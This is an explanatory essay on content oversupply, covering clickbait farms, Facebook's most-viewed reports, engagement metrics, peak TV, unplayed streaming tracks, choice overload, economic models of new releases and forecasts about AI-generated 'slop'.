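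Most of these pages had no political allegiance. They published celebrity gossip and cute animals until an election or crisis made outrage profitable. Former employees of Twinmark Media, a clickbait company in the Philippines, said they had promoted Rodrigo Duterte in the 2016 presidential campaign because articles favouring him did well. According to Hao, Facebook and Google paid the company as much as $8 million before Facebook removed its pages in 2019, though neither Facebook nor Google confirmed the amount. In Myanmar, false stories about armed Muslim mobs spread widely before and during the army's killing of Rohingya civilians in 2017. Hao could not establish whether most of these stories were written for money or for political ends.

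This material also reached many Americans. In October 2019 Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook, wrote an internal report on pages run mainly from Macedonia and Kosovo. *Facebook's algorithms fueled massive foreign propaganda campaigns during the 2020 election* (Menczer, 2021) cites his estimates that the pages reached 140 million Americans a month and that 75% of the people who saw their posts had never followed any of them. The pages included all of the 15 largest for Christian Americans and ten of the 15 largest for Black Americans, one of which reached 30 million people a month, according to Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021). Hao's article gives the total reach as "nearly half a million Americans", which must be a mistake for nearly half of all Americans, since a single page reached 60 times that many.

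Reach measures exposure, and it usually counts someone who scrolled past one post in a month the same as someone who read fifty. It does show that Facebook was distributing the pages well beyond the people who had asked for them. The company replied that the people behind the pages were "financially motivated spammers, not overt influence ops", which hardly answers the complaint about low-quality content.

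Facebook began expelling publishers of copied material in early 2019. But it mostly checked whether videos were original and largely ignored plagiarised articles, and expelled operators could appeal and return within hours. In 2021 Hao and Allen found more than 2,000 pages in Cambodia and Vietnam that behaved like clickbait operations, and over 400 foreign-run pages aimed mainly at Americans. Facebook called the analysis flawed and said many of the pages had never earned money from the company. Pages in Vietnam and Cambodia were also downloading old footage and rebroadcasting it as live. The researcher Victoire Rio came across this after Myanmar's coup in February 2021, when she saw the same broadcast twice while looking for her friends in live videos of the protests.

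### Facebook's lists of what people saw most

In August 2021 Facebook published its first quarterly report on the most viewed links, websites, Pages and posts in Americans' feeds. According to Bond (2021), in *Facebook Reveals Most Viewed Posts To Rebut Claims It's Rife With Disinformation*, the company wanted to rebut claims that inflammatory politics dominated the platform. Many of the leading Pages posted about pets, cooking and family, or shared what Facebook's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) called "relatable viral content".

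The most viewed link in Facebook's report, with 87.2 million views, led to a site that charged people to spend time with former players of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, according to WIRED's *How an Obscure Green Bay Packers Site Became the Biggest Thing* (2021). A hemp shop and a recipe site were also in the top five. A Washington Post journalist compared the list to a junk-mail folder, according to Marketing Brew's *Facebook's report on its most viewed content draws skepticism* (2021). The Packers site's Facebook page had only 4,109 followers. Zuckerman (2021), in *What content is popular on Facebook?*, suspected that the site had paid for advertising but could not confirm it from Facebook's public archive.

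Facebook's lists also depended on its counting method, which ranked items by how many people saw them, regardless of how often each person did. A link that 100 people saw once would rank above a link that 50 people saw 20 times each, even though the second appeared ten times as often. The Markup's *How we investigated Facebook's most popular content* (2021) counted every appearance in the feeds of 1,315 volunteers during the following quarter. By that measure, many sensationalist news and opinion sites appeared more often than mainstream news. The panel was tiny compared with Facebook's 220 million American users, but it shows that Facebook could have reported much less reassuring results from the same kind of data.

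### Why people consume what they say they dislike

Three facts explain some of the apparent contradiction. Adults complained about Elsagate videos that mostly toddlers watched. Most people who saw the Macedonian pages had never chosen to follow them. People click on a headline before reading the article, so a click reflects what they hoped for and is weak evidence of whether they liked it. Watch time and Facebook's count of people who came straight back to the site after clicking both help to measure whether they did.

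They don't help with people who know what they are watching, stay for an hour and later wish they hadn't. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled this behaviour in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a user has both impulsive preferences, which respond to whatever is on the screen, and forward-looking preferences about how the whole session turns out. Whenever the next item is tempting enough, the user continues on impulse, and the platform sees only that they continued.

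A simplified version with invented figures shows the difficulty. Suppose a viewer finds the first five videos of an evening worthwhile and would like to stop there, but each further video has a 50% chance of hooking them. On average they will watch one extra video, for a total of six. If the platform finds videos that hook them 90% of the time, they will watch nine extra, for a total of 14, and the platform will record that viewing has more than doubled. But if each worthwhile video gives the viewer two points of value and each extra one takes one away, the value of the evening has fallen from nine points to one. A different platform with 13 worthwhile videos and the original 50% hook rate would also record 14 views, but the evening would be worth 25 points.

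Both platforms have the same viewing figures, so even a company that cared only about its users' welfare could not tell from those figures how well it was serving them. It might learn more from the users who leave. At a hook rate of 95%, a viewer would watch 19 extra videos and the evening would be worth minus nine points. A viewer who foresaw this would do better to delete the app. The platform's viewing would therefore rise as it made its videos more tempting, then fall to zero when viewers left.

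Engagement can be a poor guide to quality even when users aren't acting on impulse. When few people have seen an item, its early clicks are largely luck, and a ranking that favours popular items amplifies the effect of that luck. Menczer and his colleagues found that this tends to lower the overall quality of what an algorithm recommends. In a game they built to imitate a news feed, players were also more likely to like or share articles from unreliable sources when they could see that many others had done so.

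In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed about 800 Twitter users on tweets the site's ranking had chosen for them and on the newest tweets from accounts they followed. Their paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking chose. Of those tweets, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest political tweets, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. When the researchers reordered the tweets by how much each user said they wanted to see them, users' feeds contained less anger and hostility, but might also have contained more tweets from people who agreed with them.

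### The case that viewing shows enjoyment

YouTube took the opposite view when it explained its 2012 change, writing that if people were watching more, they were happier with what they had found. There are good reasons to take this view seriously. People asked what they would like to see may describe the preferences they wish they had, and Facebook's users might have done this when they said they preferred informative headlines. Answering a survey also requires no sacrifice, while people who spend an hour on one thing give up the chance to spend it on another.

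Some of the evidence usually cited against the platforms also fits this view. Users in the Twitter experiment slightly preferred the ranked selection to the newest tweets when the comparison included non-political posts. Facebook's popular Pages about pets and cooking may have been trivial, but there is no sign in the viewing figures that people regretted looking at them. Bridle was horrified by the violent cartoons but thought ordinary nursery-rhyme videos made children happy and gave everyone a break.

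This argument works best when people know what they are getting and can easily stop. It therefore does little to defend a headline that withholds the facts or a video that autoplays for a two-year-old. For adults, it depends on how much of their viewing they would cut if they could decide in advance. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied this in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some people to use social media less and let some set limits on their future screen time. People who could set limits used their phones substantially less, without being paid to. From these results, the economists estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use.

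If that is right, just over two-thirds of the time people spend on social media reflects something they want. The estimate covers whole apps, including messages from friends, so the unwanted share could be much higher for clickbait, or lower for cat videos.

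## 2014–2023: Complaints about too much content, and what the extra supply did for audiences

People who objected to eHow or to the Elsagate videos thought the material was bad. From 2014, marketers, television executives and record companies began to complain about quantity alone, and some of them said that much of the extra material was good. Most were producers who were finding it harder to get noticed, so audiences may not have had the same problem.

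### Content shock

In *Content Shock*, the marketing consultant Mark Schaefer (2014) wrote for businesses that publish free articles and videos to attract customers. When supply outgrows demand, prices normally fall. Free content can't get cheaper, so Schaefer argued that its producers must spend more to win each reader. He cited estimates that the amount of material on the web was doubling every 9 to 24 months. People already consumed nearly 11 hours of content a day, and that figure could not rise forever. If demand stayed flat and supply doubled every 24 months, the average item would have an eighth of its original audience after six years.

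Schaefer used his own blog as an example. In 2009 he spent five hours a week on it and valued his time at $100 an hour, so he was in effect paying his readers $500 a week for their attention. He estimated that the figure had risen to $1,500 by 2014 and expected it to reach $3,000 the following year. At some point the blog would cost more than it brought in. A large company could afford to continue for longer, so he predicted that "deep pockets" would win and that newcomers would find it almost impossible to build an audience.

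Shel Holtz, in *Six reasons there will be no Content Shock*, replied that people had worried about information overload since Seneca's time, but it had never arrived. He cited a Northwestern University study in which very few Americans felt overwhelmed by the news and information available to them, and those who did tended to have weak online skills. He also pointed out that nobody tries to read everything. People faced with a full magazine rack pick out only what interests them, so *Modern Ferret* is read by people who keep ferrets. He added that filters were improving, and he believed that good work would still find an audience. His example was the novelist Terry Fallis, who could not find an agent, released his book as a podcast, and went on to win a Canadian prize for humour.

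Fallis's success shows that an unknown writer could find an audience, but not how often this happened, because the good books that nobody noticed aren't available as examples. Holtz made a stronger case about readers, and Schaefer agreed with him. Schaefer's original post had called the trend good news for consumers, who would get more choice and better content. His reply three days later, *A Content Shock Parable* (Schaefer, 2014), tells the story of Harold Parsley, who ran the only fast-food restaurant in a Texas town of 5,611 people. Parsley leased empty lots and put up signs announcing new branches that he never meant to build, hoping to scare off Kentucky Fried Chicken. The chains came anyway and he had to close, but his customers had more to eat and paid less for it.

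In *Content shock re-visited*, published three years after his first post, Schaefer argued that events had proved him right. He cited figures showing that in 2011 a brand that did everything well could expect its unpaid Facebook posts to reach 26% of its followers, and that this had since fallen below 1%. Facebook said that an average user could be shown over 1,500 stories a day, so it had to cut most of them. But Facebook also chose which stories to cut and sold advertising to the brands that were losing free reach, so oversupply can't account for the whole fall.

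Schaefer's other figures came from the analytics firm TrackMaven, which found that brands' output per channel had risen 35% in a year while engagement with it fell 17%. If the 17% refers to each post, a typical brand still got about 12% more engagement in total but had to make 35% more posts to get it, which fits Schaefer's claim about rising costs. The figures don't measure whether readers were worse off.

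### "Simply too much television"

John Landgraf, who ran the American cable network FX, thought viewers were suffering as well. On 7 August 2015 he told a meeting of television critics that there was "simply too much television", according to MediaVillage's *FX's John Landgraf Tells TCA There Is "Too Much Television"* (2015). FX's researchers had counted 371 scripted series (dramas and comedies) in 2014 and expected more than 400 in 2015. Landgraf said he could no longer keep track of the companies making series, let alone the series. He reasoned that splitting a fixed audience among 400 shows instead of 280 must lower the ratings of most shows. The average would fall by 30%. New series also had to compete with almost every good old one, because streaming services now kept them permanently available.

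Landgraf thought there were so many good shows that viewers had trouble finding the great ones. In Michigan Public's *There's too much TV to keep up. Have we hit the limit?* (2022), the NPR critic Linda Holmes acknowledged that his complaint might be self-serving, since he had his own shows to promote, but she recognised the problem. She could ignore terrible television, but she was overwhelmed by the supply of perfectly watchable series, such as the ten-episode story that should have run for four.

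Ted Sarandos, Netflix's head of content, disagreed. He told Erlichman (2016), in *The 'Golden Age of TV' Has A Lot of People Worried*, that another show would have been too many when four networks shared three hours of prime time, but that there was "no such thing as too much TV" now that viewers chose their own favourites. Sarandos also had a stake in the question, because Netflix was doubling its output of original programmes that year. His argument applies better to a viewer with unusual tastes than to Holmes, who was paid to watch a bit of everything.

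Landgraf also forecast that the number of series would peak in 2015 or 2016. The 2015 count was 409, later revised to about 420. Early in 2016 he moved the predicted peak to 2016 or 2017 (TBI Vision, 2016). That summer he said the decline would begin by 2019 at the latest (Next TV, 2016), and in January 2017 he expected the number to keep rising that year and probably in 2018 (Broadcasting & Cable, 2017). FX counted 487 series for 2017 and 495 for 2018. The total fell by 7% in 2020, when the pandemic delayed production, but recovered to 559 in 2021.

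Landgraf's reasoning had worked for broadcast and cable television, which he knew best. TheWrap's *Peak TV Hits 455 Original Scripted Series in 2016* (2016) reported that the number of series fell that year on broadcast networks (from 150 to 145), basic cable (188 to 181) and premium cable (37 to 36). Subtracting these from FX's totals leaves 46 streaming series in 2015 and 93 in 2016, so streaming accounted for all the growth. There had been six streaming series in 2011. The audience for each show on a traditional channel was shrinking, much as Landgraf had said it would, but streaming companies were still spending heavily on new series.

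In early 2023, Landgraf correctly predicted that the number of series had peaked. FX had counted 599 for 2022, and Landgraf, who admitted that he had been wrong before, said "I think that 599 is the peak", according to Next TV's *TV Peaked Anew in 2022* (2023). He had better evidence this time, because American orders for scripted series had fallen 24% in the second half of 2022. The count for 2023 was 516, down 14% from a 2022 total that FX had by then rounded to 600, according to TheWrap's *Peak TV Is Over* (2024). Strikes by writers and actors stopped production for part of 2023, but Landgraf said companies had been cancelling projects before the strikes, and he also blamed rising costs.

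The decline therefore started with the companies paying for the shows. FX's counts don't show whether viewers found choosing easier with 516 series than with 600. They are also a poor guide to material that costs almost nothing to make, because its producers can continue with audiences too small to sustain a drama.

### Songs that nobody played

Recorded music had become much cheaper to make and release than television. Spotify said it was receiving 20,000 new tracks a day in the first half of 2018, close to 40,000 in April 2019 and over 60,000 in February 2021. In September 2022 the heads of Universal Music and Warner Music both said that streaming platforms were receiving about 100,000 a day. From these figures, Music Business Worldwide's *It's happened* (2022) calculated that daily uploads had grown fivefold in four years.

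That comparison mixes two kinds of count. In *OOPS! 100,000 tracks a day are NOT uploaded to Spotify*, Houghton reported an analysis by Billboard's Glenn Peoples, who found that Spotify received about 49,000 tracks on an average day in 2022. That was about two and a half times the 2018 level, but lower than in early 2021. Houghton suggested that musicians stuck at home during the pandemic had temporarily pushed the number up. SoundCloud, which is popular with amateurs, averaged 123,000 a day.

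The data firm Luminate, which counts recordings delivered to any streaming service, recorded 93,400 new tracks a day in 2022 and 103,500 in 2023. The catalogue grew more slowly than these figures suggest. At 103,500 a day, about 38 million tracks would have arrived in 2023, but the total available rose by only 26 million, from 158 million to 184 million, presumably because many older tracks disappeared. The daily figure fell to 99,000 in 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *There are now more than 200m tracks on audio streaming services* (2025).

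Most of these recordings had almost no audience. Of the 184 million tracks available at the end of 2023, 45.6 million were not played that year, according to Music Business Worldwide's *158 million tracks had 1,000 plays or fewer* (2024). Another 34 million had between one and ten plays, and 86% of all tracks had 1,000 or fewer.

Spotify already had many unplayed songs in 2013, when it said that listeners had played 80% of its 20 million tracks at least once, according to Tone Deaf. That left about four million that nobody had played. Someone then built Forgotify, a web app that played only those songs. The Next Web questioned how long it could last, because each song stopped qualifying once somebody listened to it. The unplayed share was 24% in 2022 and 25% in 2023. These later figures each cover a single year and all the main services, so they aren't strictly comparable with Spotify's.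 Still, the number of unplayed songs had grown about elevenfold in a decade, while their share of the catalogue had changed much less.

Record companies made two complaints about the extra supply. One was that new artists could not stand out. Warner's Steve Cooper said it was difficult to separate one song from the other 99,999 that arrived the same day. But a song that nobody plays takes no listeners from anyone. A new artist competes with the much smaller number of recordings that people might choose instead, including old ones. Schaefer's average has the same weakness, because if most new articles attract nobody, the number of articles can double without halving the audience for the rest.

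The other complaint was dilution, a fall in what each work earns because works multiply faster than demand. Spotify paid royalties from a common pool, according to each track's share of plays. It said that 99.5% of plays went to tracks with at least 1,000 a year, so the rest together took roughly 0.5% of the pool. In 2024 it stopped paying for tracks below that threshold, tens of millions of which had been earning an average of two cents a month, according to Spotify (2024). The change helped other artists a little, but the amount was too small to explain anyone's falling income. Thirty-second recordings of rain or white noise could take more from the pool if people played them all night, and the threshold would not stop those.

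### Does more choice put people off?

Landgraf's claim that viewers were overwhelmed resembles what psychologists call choice overload, in which people with more options become less willing to choose or less happy with their choice. In the best-known experiment, by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, 30% of shoppers offered six kinds of jam bought a jar, compared with 3% of those offered 24, according to the British Psychological Society.

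Other researchers often failed to find the effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants in all. The average effect of a larger choice was virtually zero, but results varied widely, and in some experiments people did better with more options. Scheibehenne and colleagues identified several conditions that might be necessary for overload but none that was enough to produce it.

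In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) re-examined when choice overload occurs. They found that a large selection causes overload when the options are hard to compare, when the decision is difficult (because of a time limit, for example), when people don't know what they like, and when they want to choose with as little effort as possible. Once they took these conditions into account, the overall effect was significant, and it appeared whether researchers measured satisfaction, regret, putting off the decision or switching to something else afterwards.

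The two reviews can both be right, because if extra options hurt people in some circumstances and help them in others, the average effect can be close to zero. Someone who is tired and wants to watch something good, but has nothing in mind, meets most of the conditions in the 2015 review. None of those conditions applies to a person who opens Spotify to play a particular song, and that person would not notice if the catalogue doubled.

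Neither review is much use for understanding catalogues as large as Spotify's, because nobody chooses among 184 million songs the way a shopper chooses among 24 jams. A service's software shows each person a few dozen, and a ranked feed plays the next video without the viewer having to choose. Feed users are therefore unlikely to suffer from choice overload, but they depend heavily on how well the software chooses.

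### Why extra releases can be worth having

The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel studied what audiences gained from a large increase in recorded music. The number of new music products released each year in the United States tripled between 2000 and 2008. Digital technology had made songs much cheaper to record, promote and distribute, so releases grew even though revenue from recorded music was falling steeply.

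People usually attributed the benefit of the internet to unlimited shelf space. A shop can stock only popular records, while a website can also offer a "long tail" of obscure ones. Each obscure record adds little for most listeners, who have better substitutes. In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) argued that cheaper production brings a different and larger benefit, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which songs people will like.

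Suppose a record company releases a song only if it expects the song to earn more than it costs to release. If that cost falls, the company will also release songs with somewhat worse prospects. Because its forecasts are imperfect, some of these songs will turn out to be very popular, and nobody would have heard them if the cost hadn't fallen. If its forecasts were perfect, every added song would earn less than the old cost, so none of them could be a hit.

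To measure the difference, the economists first used 2011 sales of digital tracks in 17 countries to estimate how much people liked each song and how readily they would replace one song with another. They then used patterns from 2010 to predict the appeal of songs released in the United States in 2011, based on facts known before release, such as the artist's earlier sales, genre and record label. The predictions explained only about 32% of the variation in the songs' actual appeal.

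Finally, Aguiar and Waldfogel removed two-thirds of the year's new songs, about 90,000, from the model in two ways. Removing the songs with the lowest predicted appeal, to simulate a world in which releasing music had stayed expensive, reduced consumer surplus (the value listeners get beyond what they pay) by $10.09 million. Removing the songs that actually did worst, as a company with perfect foresight would have done, reduced it by only $0.51 million, making the first loss 19.8 times the second. When they also counted revenue and the cost of making the songs, the ratio was 11.6.

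The first ratio hardly changed when they varied how closely one song could substitute for another. It depended much more on how well companies can forecast. When they fitted the predictions to the 2011 songs, which makes forecasting look a little easier than it was, the ratio fell to 13. When they gave the model artificial extra information, so that it explained 43% of the variation, the ratio fell to about 7.6. The working paper, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016), had the same main result of nearly 20. Its abstract used more cautious wording, describing the gain as larger "perhaps by more than an order of magnitude".

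A ratio of 20 is probably too high, because the model used an artist's sales history but not the song itself, which a record company's staff had heard. Still, the major companies often misjudged songs. Those they passed over and independent labels released made up a growing share of bestsellers after 2000. The ratio would keep falling as forecasts improved, and would reach 1 if they were perfect. But even at 7.6, most of the benefit from adding songs would come from the unpredictability of success.

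The ratio also makes the benefit sound bigger than it was. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that in 2011 Americans gained $43.5 million from all the songs that cheaper production had made possible since about 2000. That is about 14 cents a person, in a year when recorded music sales came to $7 billion. The figure is small partly because listeners already had over two million other tracks to choose from. By the same model, access to everything outside the 100,000 most popular tracks was worth $86.4 million, or twice as much. The factor of 20 therefore applies to equal increases in the number of songs, not to the total benefits of new production and the long tail.

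There is a more basic limit to what the model can show about excess. Its formula for consumer surplus is

CS = (M/α) × ln(D^(1−σ) + 1)

where M is the size of the market, α converts enjoyment into dollars, σ measures how similar listeners find the songs, and D is a sum to which every available song contributes a positive amount. Adding a song always increases D, so it always increases the surplus, however bad the song is. The model can estimate how much people gained from more music, but it could never have found that they lost.

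It leaves out the time people spend searching, which is what Landgraf and Holmes were complaining about. Aguiar and Waldfogel justified the omission by pointing out that new and independent artists were taking a growing share of the bestseller lists, so listeners were evidently still finding good music. In the working paper they added that online radio may even have reduced the time that searching takes, because it can try a new song on a few people who like similar music, while a broadcast station takes up the time of thousands. This is decent evidence for music in 2011, but it would not apply to a market where search had got worse.

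### When the average falls and the best improves

The average quality of releases matters most to someone who picks at random. For people who use reviews, charts or recommendations, a better measure is the quality of the work at a fixed rank, such as the 10th or 100th best of the month. Economists call this kth-best quality.

Suppose producers release 1,000 works in one month, and their quality follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 10th best work is at the cutoff for the top 1%, about 2.33 standard deviations above the average. The 100th best is at the cutoff for the top 10%, about 1.28 standard deviations above.

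Suppose production gets cheaper and standards slip, so that a later month brings 3,000 works with an average of −0.5 and the same spread. The 10th best is in the top 0.33%, about 2.71 above the average, so it scores 2.21, which is worse than the 10th best of the earlier month. The 100th best is in the top 3.3%, about 1.83 above the average, so it scores 1.33, which is better than before. The works ranked about 60th are equally good in both months.

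This example assumes that everybody's standards slip, including those of the people who made the first 1,000 works. If those people carried on as before and others added 2,000 works averaging −0.75, the overall average would still be −0.5, but the results would be quite different:

| Works released in the month | Average | 10th best | 100th best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 averaging 0 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.28 |
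| 3,000 averaging −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.21 | 1.33 |
| The original 1,000, plus 2,000 averaging −0.75 | −0.5 | 2.39 | 1.46 |

In the last row, quality rises at both ranks because the original 1,000 works are all still there. It would fall only if established makers produced less or took less care, which might happen if the extra supply reduced their income.

In the middle row, someone who watches only the ten most acclaimed series would be slightly worse off, while someone who listens to a hundred songs a month would find better ones towards the end of the list. A person with a narrow interest also has more to gain, because they have to go a long way down the general ranking to find anything suitable. All of them need a reliable ranking, since without one they would be choosing nearly at random and would lose the full half a standard deviation.

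How much extra supply improves the best works also depends on how quality is distributed. A bell curve has very few extreme values, so tripling the number of works raises the quality of the very best only a little. Outstanding works are more common in an exponential distribution with the same spread. If quality followed that distribution, tripling the supply would raise quality at every rank near the top by about 1.1. That would more than make up for a fall of 0.5 in the average, even for people who want only the ten best works. Economists have since tested the model on books published after AI writing tools arrived, when the number of new titles grew much faster than music releases had.

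## 2019–2025: Predictions about synthetic text and video

The first prominent warnings about machine-written text concerned deception more than poor quality. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any passage a user gave it, often for several plausible paragraphs. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI said it was withholding the full version because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It released a much smaller version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full one in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

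OpenAI gave no date or quantity in its warning, so its accuracy is hard to judge. Nine months without known misuse are weak evidence against it, because GPT-2's text often went off topic and spammers who used the model had no reason to disclose it.

*Business (mis)Use Cases of Generative AI* (2020) describes six workshop sessions in which people imagined the year 2030. Participants expected lower costs to bring many more fakes, but thought each fake might matter less once fakes were everywhere. Some suggested that machine-written text might be better than human writing for some purposes, and that bookshops might keep a small section at the back for books "written by humans".

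*The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite*, a September 2020 Atlantic article by Renée DiResta, was the best-known early forecast of unlimited supply. It appeared soon after OpenAI began offering a stronger model, GPT-3, which wrote part of the article. DiResta, who researched disinformation campaigns at Stanford, described "Alice Donovan", a freelance journalist invented by Russian military intelligence. Donovan's editors found that she had plagiarised some of her articles. DiResta predicted that AI would remove such clues and make the supply of propaganda "essentially infinite". She expected detection to become an arms race, leading users and platforms to stop judging posts one at a time and rely on who had posted them. She also expected communities that made members prove they were real to become more attractive.

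DiResta cited an estimate that by 2016 people paid to support the Chinese government online were already posting 450 million comments a year without AI. Very few articles from the fake media outlet connected with Donovan had reached a mass audience. DiResta did not find this reassuring, because a crowd of fake commenters can make an opinion look popular even if nobody reads any one comment closely.

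### The 90% claim

The most widely repeated number came from Europol, the European Union's police agency. Its 2022 report *Facing reality?* said that experts thought "as much as 90%" of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". The report's only source for the figure was *Deepfakes*, a 2020 book by the political writer and consultant Nina Schick, cited without a page number.

Schick gave several versions of the estimate. In an undated article, probably from 2020, she wrote that some experts expected 90% of online video to be synthetic within five to seven years, which would put the deadline between 2025 and 2027. She conceded that this might be "an ambitious estimate". In *The hope and peril of synthetic content*, she told Schaefer (2021), the marketing consultant who had predicted "content shock" in 2014, that within five to seven years it would become evident that AI had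 made all content, wholly or partly. Two months later she told Wiblin and Harris (2021), on the 80,000 Hours podcast, that experts expected up to 90% of audiovisual content to be synthetic by the end of the decade, and called this "a really punchy stat". *Nina Schick*, her biography on the website of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, describes the book as predicting that over 90% of all online content would be synthetic by 2030. After ChatGPT appeared, she brought the date forward. PetaPixel's *90% of Online Content Could be Generated by AI by 2025* (2023) quotes her as saying, "We might reach 90 percent of online content generated by AI by 2025."

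On the podcast, Schick did not name the experts, but she mentioned their estimate just after praising Synthesia, a London company that sells AI-made video. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Synthesia's chief executive, Riparbelli (2025), recalled predicting five years earlier that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. He may well have been one of her experts. If so, Europol was passing on a forecast from someone whose business would benefit if people believed it. Schick has also advised Synthesia, though her biography doesn't give dates.

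Later writers repeated the number without citing the book. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025) attributed it to "experts", while Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) described it as Europol's own estimate. The Norwegian fact-checkers Faktisk.no had rated the claim not verifiable in May 2024, according to CIMPLE Explorer (2024), a database of fact-checks.

Nobody can verify the 90% prediction, partly because "synthetic" has two meanings here. Europol included anything that AI had generated or manipulated. In mid-2023 Schick told Astorga in *Generative artificial intelligence is going to change what it means to be human* that her figure meant content with "some layer" of AI creation, and gave Instagram and TikTok filters as early examples. By that definition, a holiday photograph with a filter counts, so 90% of online content could be synthetic without the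 internet becoming much worse.

The claim is much stronger if it means content made entirely by machines. *Machine-Made Media* (2023) used software to classify about 1.2 million articles published on 3,074 news sites in January 2022, three months before Europol's report, and judged 1.07% of them machine-generated. If people kept writing at the same rate, the number of machine-made articles would have had to grow about 830-fold to reach 90% of the total.

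The forecasters also didn't specify whether they were counting works or views. If a site has 900 AI clips with 10 views each and 100 human-made clips with 10,000 views each, AI clips make up 90% of the clips but get less than 1% of the views.

### Filters will catch up

People who doubted that AI content would ruin the internet usually argued from earlier complaints. Some predicted that better filters would solve the problem, as Google's Panda update had for a while with content farms. Jason Crawford makes this case in his Roots of Progress essay *In defense of slop*. He points out that the growth of the internet led people to build directories, then search engines, then social media. He expects AI to help with the next set of tools, and thinks a thoughtful reader could eventually find good work more easily than before AI.

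A filter against slop doesn't need to identify who made an article. The duplicate eHow guides to applying for a credit card would have been just as useless if a machine had written them. Schick told Astorga that generators would always evolve to beat detectors, and DiResta expected much the same, but those forecasts are therefore not a strong objection to filtering. Older filters had to infer quality from clues such as links and clicks, whereas a language model can read the article and check whether it answers the question. Using a model to check articles also gets cheaper as generating them does.

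A more serious difficulty is that the platform decides what its filter selects for. Crawford's prediction depends on good design, and he presents it partly as a call to the engineers who build these systems. A company that earns money from viewing time may use an excellent filter to find the clips that are hardest to stop watching.

If the prediction is right, slop's share of what platforms show people should shrink even as its share of uploads grows. Google's Panda update arrived 16 months after Roth's article about Demand Media, which gives a rough idea of how long this might take. A similar delay starting in May 2024, when "slop" caught on as a name for AI content, would have ended in September 2025.

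### People will complain and keep watching

Facebook's users said they preferred informative headlines but clicked on uninformative ones. If AI video follows the same pattern, people will call it slop and keep watching it. Riparbelli expects a flood of "watchbait", short disposable clips made to stop people swiping, but he thinks the complaints will die down. He writes that once the novelty fades, "no one will care how a video was made", except in a few formats such as news and sport. He compares the argument over AI video to the one painters once had about cameras.

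That comparison supports him less than it seems to. People accepted photographs, but many still pay far more for a painted portrait than for a photograph of the same person, so they evidently care how a picture was made. Scientific American draws a different lesson from the past, suggesting that audiences surrounded by similar, forgettable work notice original work more and begin to demand it.

These forecasts differ on whether people will stop complaining or stop watching. View counts alone can't show which forecasts are right. A better test would be to label a clip as AI-made and put a comparable human-made one a swipe away. If the precedent holds, many people who say they dislike AI video will keep watching the AI clip.

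### Extra supply will be mostly ignored

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that people were exaggerating the effect of generative AI on false news. They reasoned that more supply increases consumption only if people want more than they can already get. The web already held far more misinformation than most people ever read, and a small minority inclined to look for it did much of the reading.

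Simon and his colleagues also doubted that AI would make false stories more effective by making them more convincing. Someone who wanted a convincing fake could already edit a picture or put a misleading caption on a real one. Schick had told Wiblin something similar in 2021, that political liars did not need deepfakes because cruder methods worked so well, though she was much more worried about the future. Simon and his colleagues did not think AI's ability to tailor a message to each reader would change much either, because whoever sends the message still has to learn about the readers, reach them and persuade them, and writing is only a small part of that work.

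If this argument holds for slop, most AI works will have almost no audience, like the 45.6 million songs that nobody played in 2023. The argument fits search engines and subscriptions better than ranked feeds. Most Americans who saw posts from the Macedonian pages had never followed any of them, so a platform can give an audience to producers nobody was looking for, in which case demand affects only whether people stay.

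Kommers and colleagues dispute the premise that demand is already satisfied. They write that "people want more content than humans can supply", meaning that each person would enjoy things that nobody makes because the audience is too small to pay for them, such as a photorealistic picture of themselves walking on the moon. Both arguments can be right about different material. False news has always been easy to write, so there can be little unmet demand for it. A cartoon starring one particular child and her dog used to cost thousands of dollars, and her parents might watch it many times. The prediction that people will ignore extra supply is therefore more likely to hold for text than for video.

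Slop can meet a demand without doing any good. Kommers and colleagues acknowledge this, since their examples of people who find slop useful include dictators who need propaganda and employees who need to hand in reports they don't believe in.

### More attempts will yield more good works

Crawford accepts that cheaper production lowers average quality, but he thinks it will bring a "golden age of creativity and experimentation", largely because nobody can reliably predict which works will succeed. That unpredictability is also why Aguiar and Waldfogel found such large gains from extra music releases. Twelve publishers rejected *Harry Potter*, and Crawford asks how many equally good books were never accepted. He also expects cheap production to let film-makers work without investors who prefer sequels, and to make it viable to produce work that only a thousand devoted fans would buy.

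Crawford's own career is one of his examples. For two and a half years his writing had about 50 subscribers, and it now has over 50,000. He could carry on for that long because publishing online cost him almost nothing, but he still had to write every essay. Readers who replied to him did not object to helping people start out with little money, but they thought AI mainly let producers capture more attention with less effort. Scientific American's examples have the same weakness. B-movies gave Francis Ford Coppola and Martin Scorsese practice at directing, but it isn't clear what someone practises by typing a one-line prompt and posting the result.

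The benefit of more attempts also depends on how much they vary. Suppose people add 100,000 AI works averaging −1 to the 1,000 human works in the earlier example, where the 10th best scored 2.33. If the AI works vary as much as the human ones, about 43 of them will score above 2.33, and the ten best works will improve. If their standard deviation is only half as large, almost certainly none will. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) warns that widespread use of the same AI tools may make writing on the web more uniform. If so, the gain would be smaller than the number of new works suggests. People could restore some of the variety by directing the tools closely, but this would take more effort.

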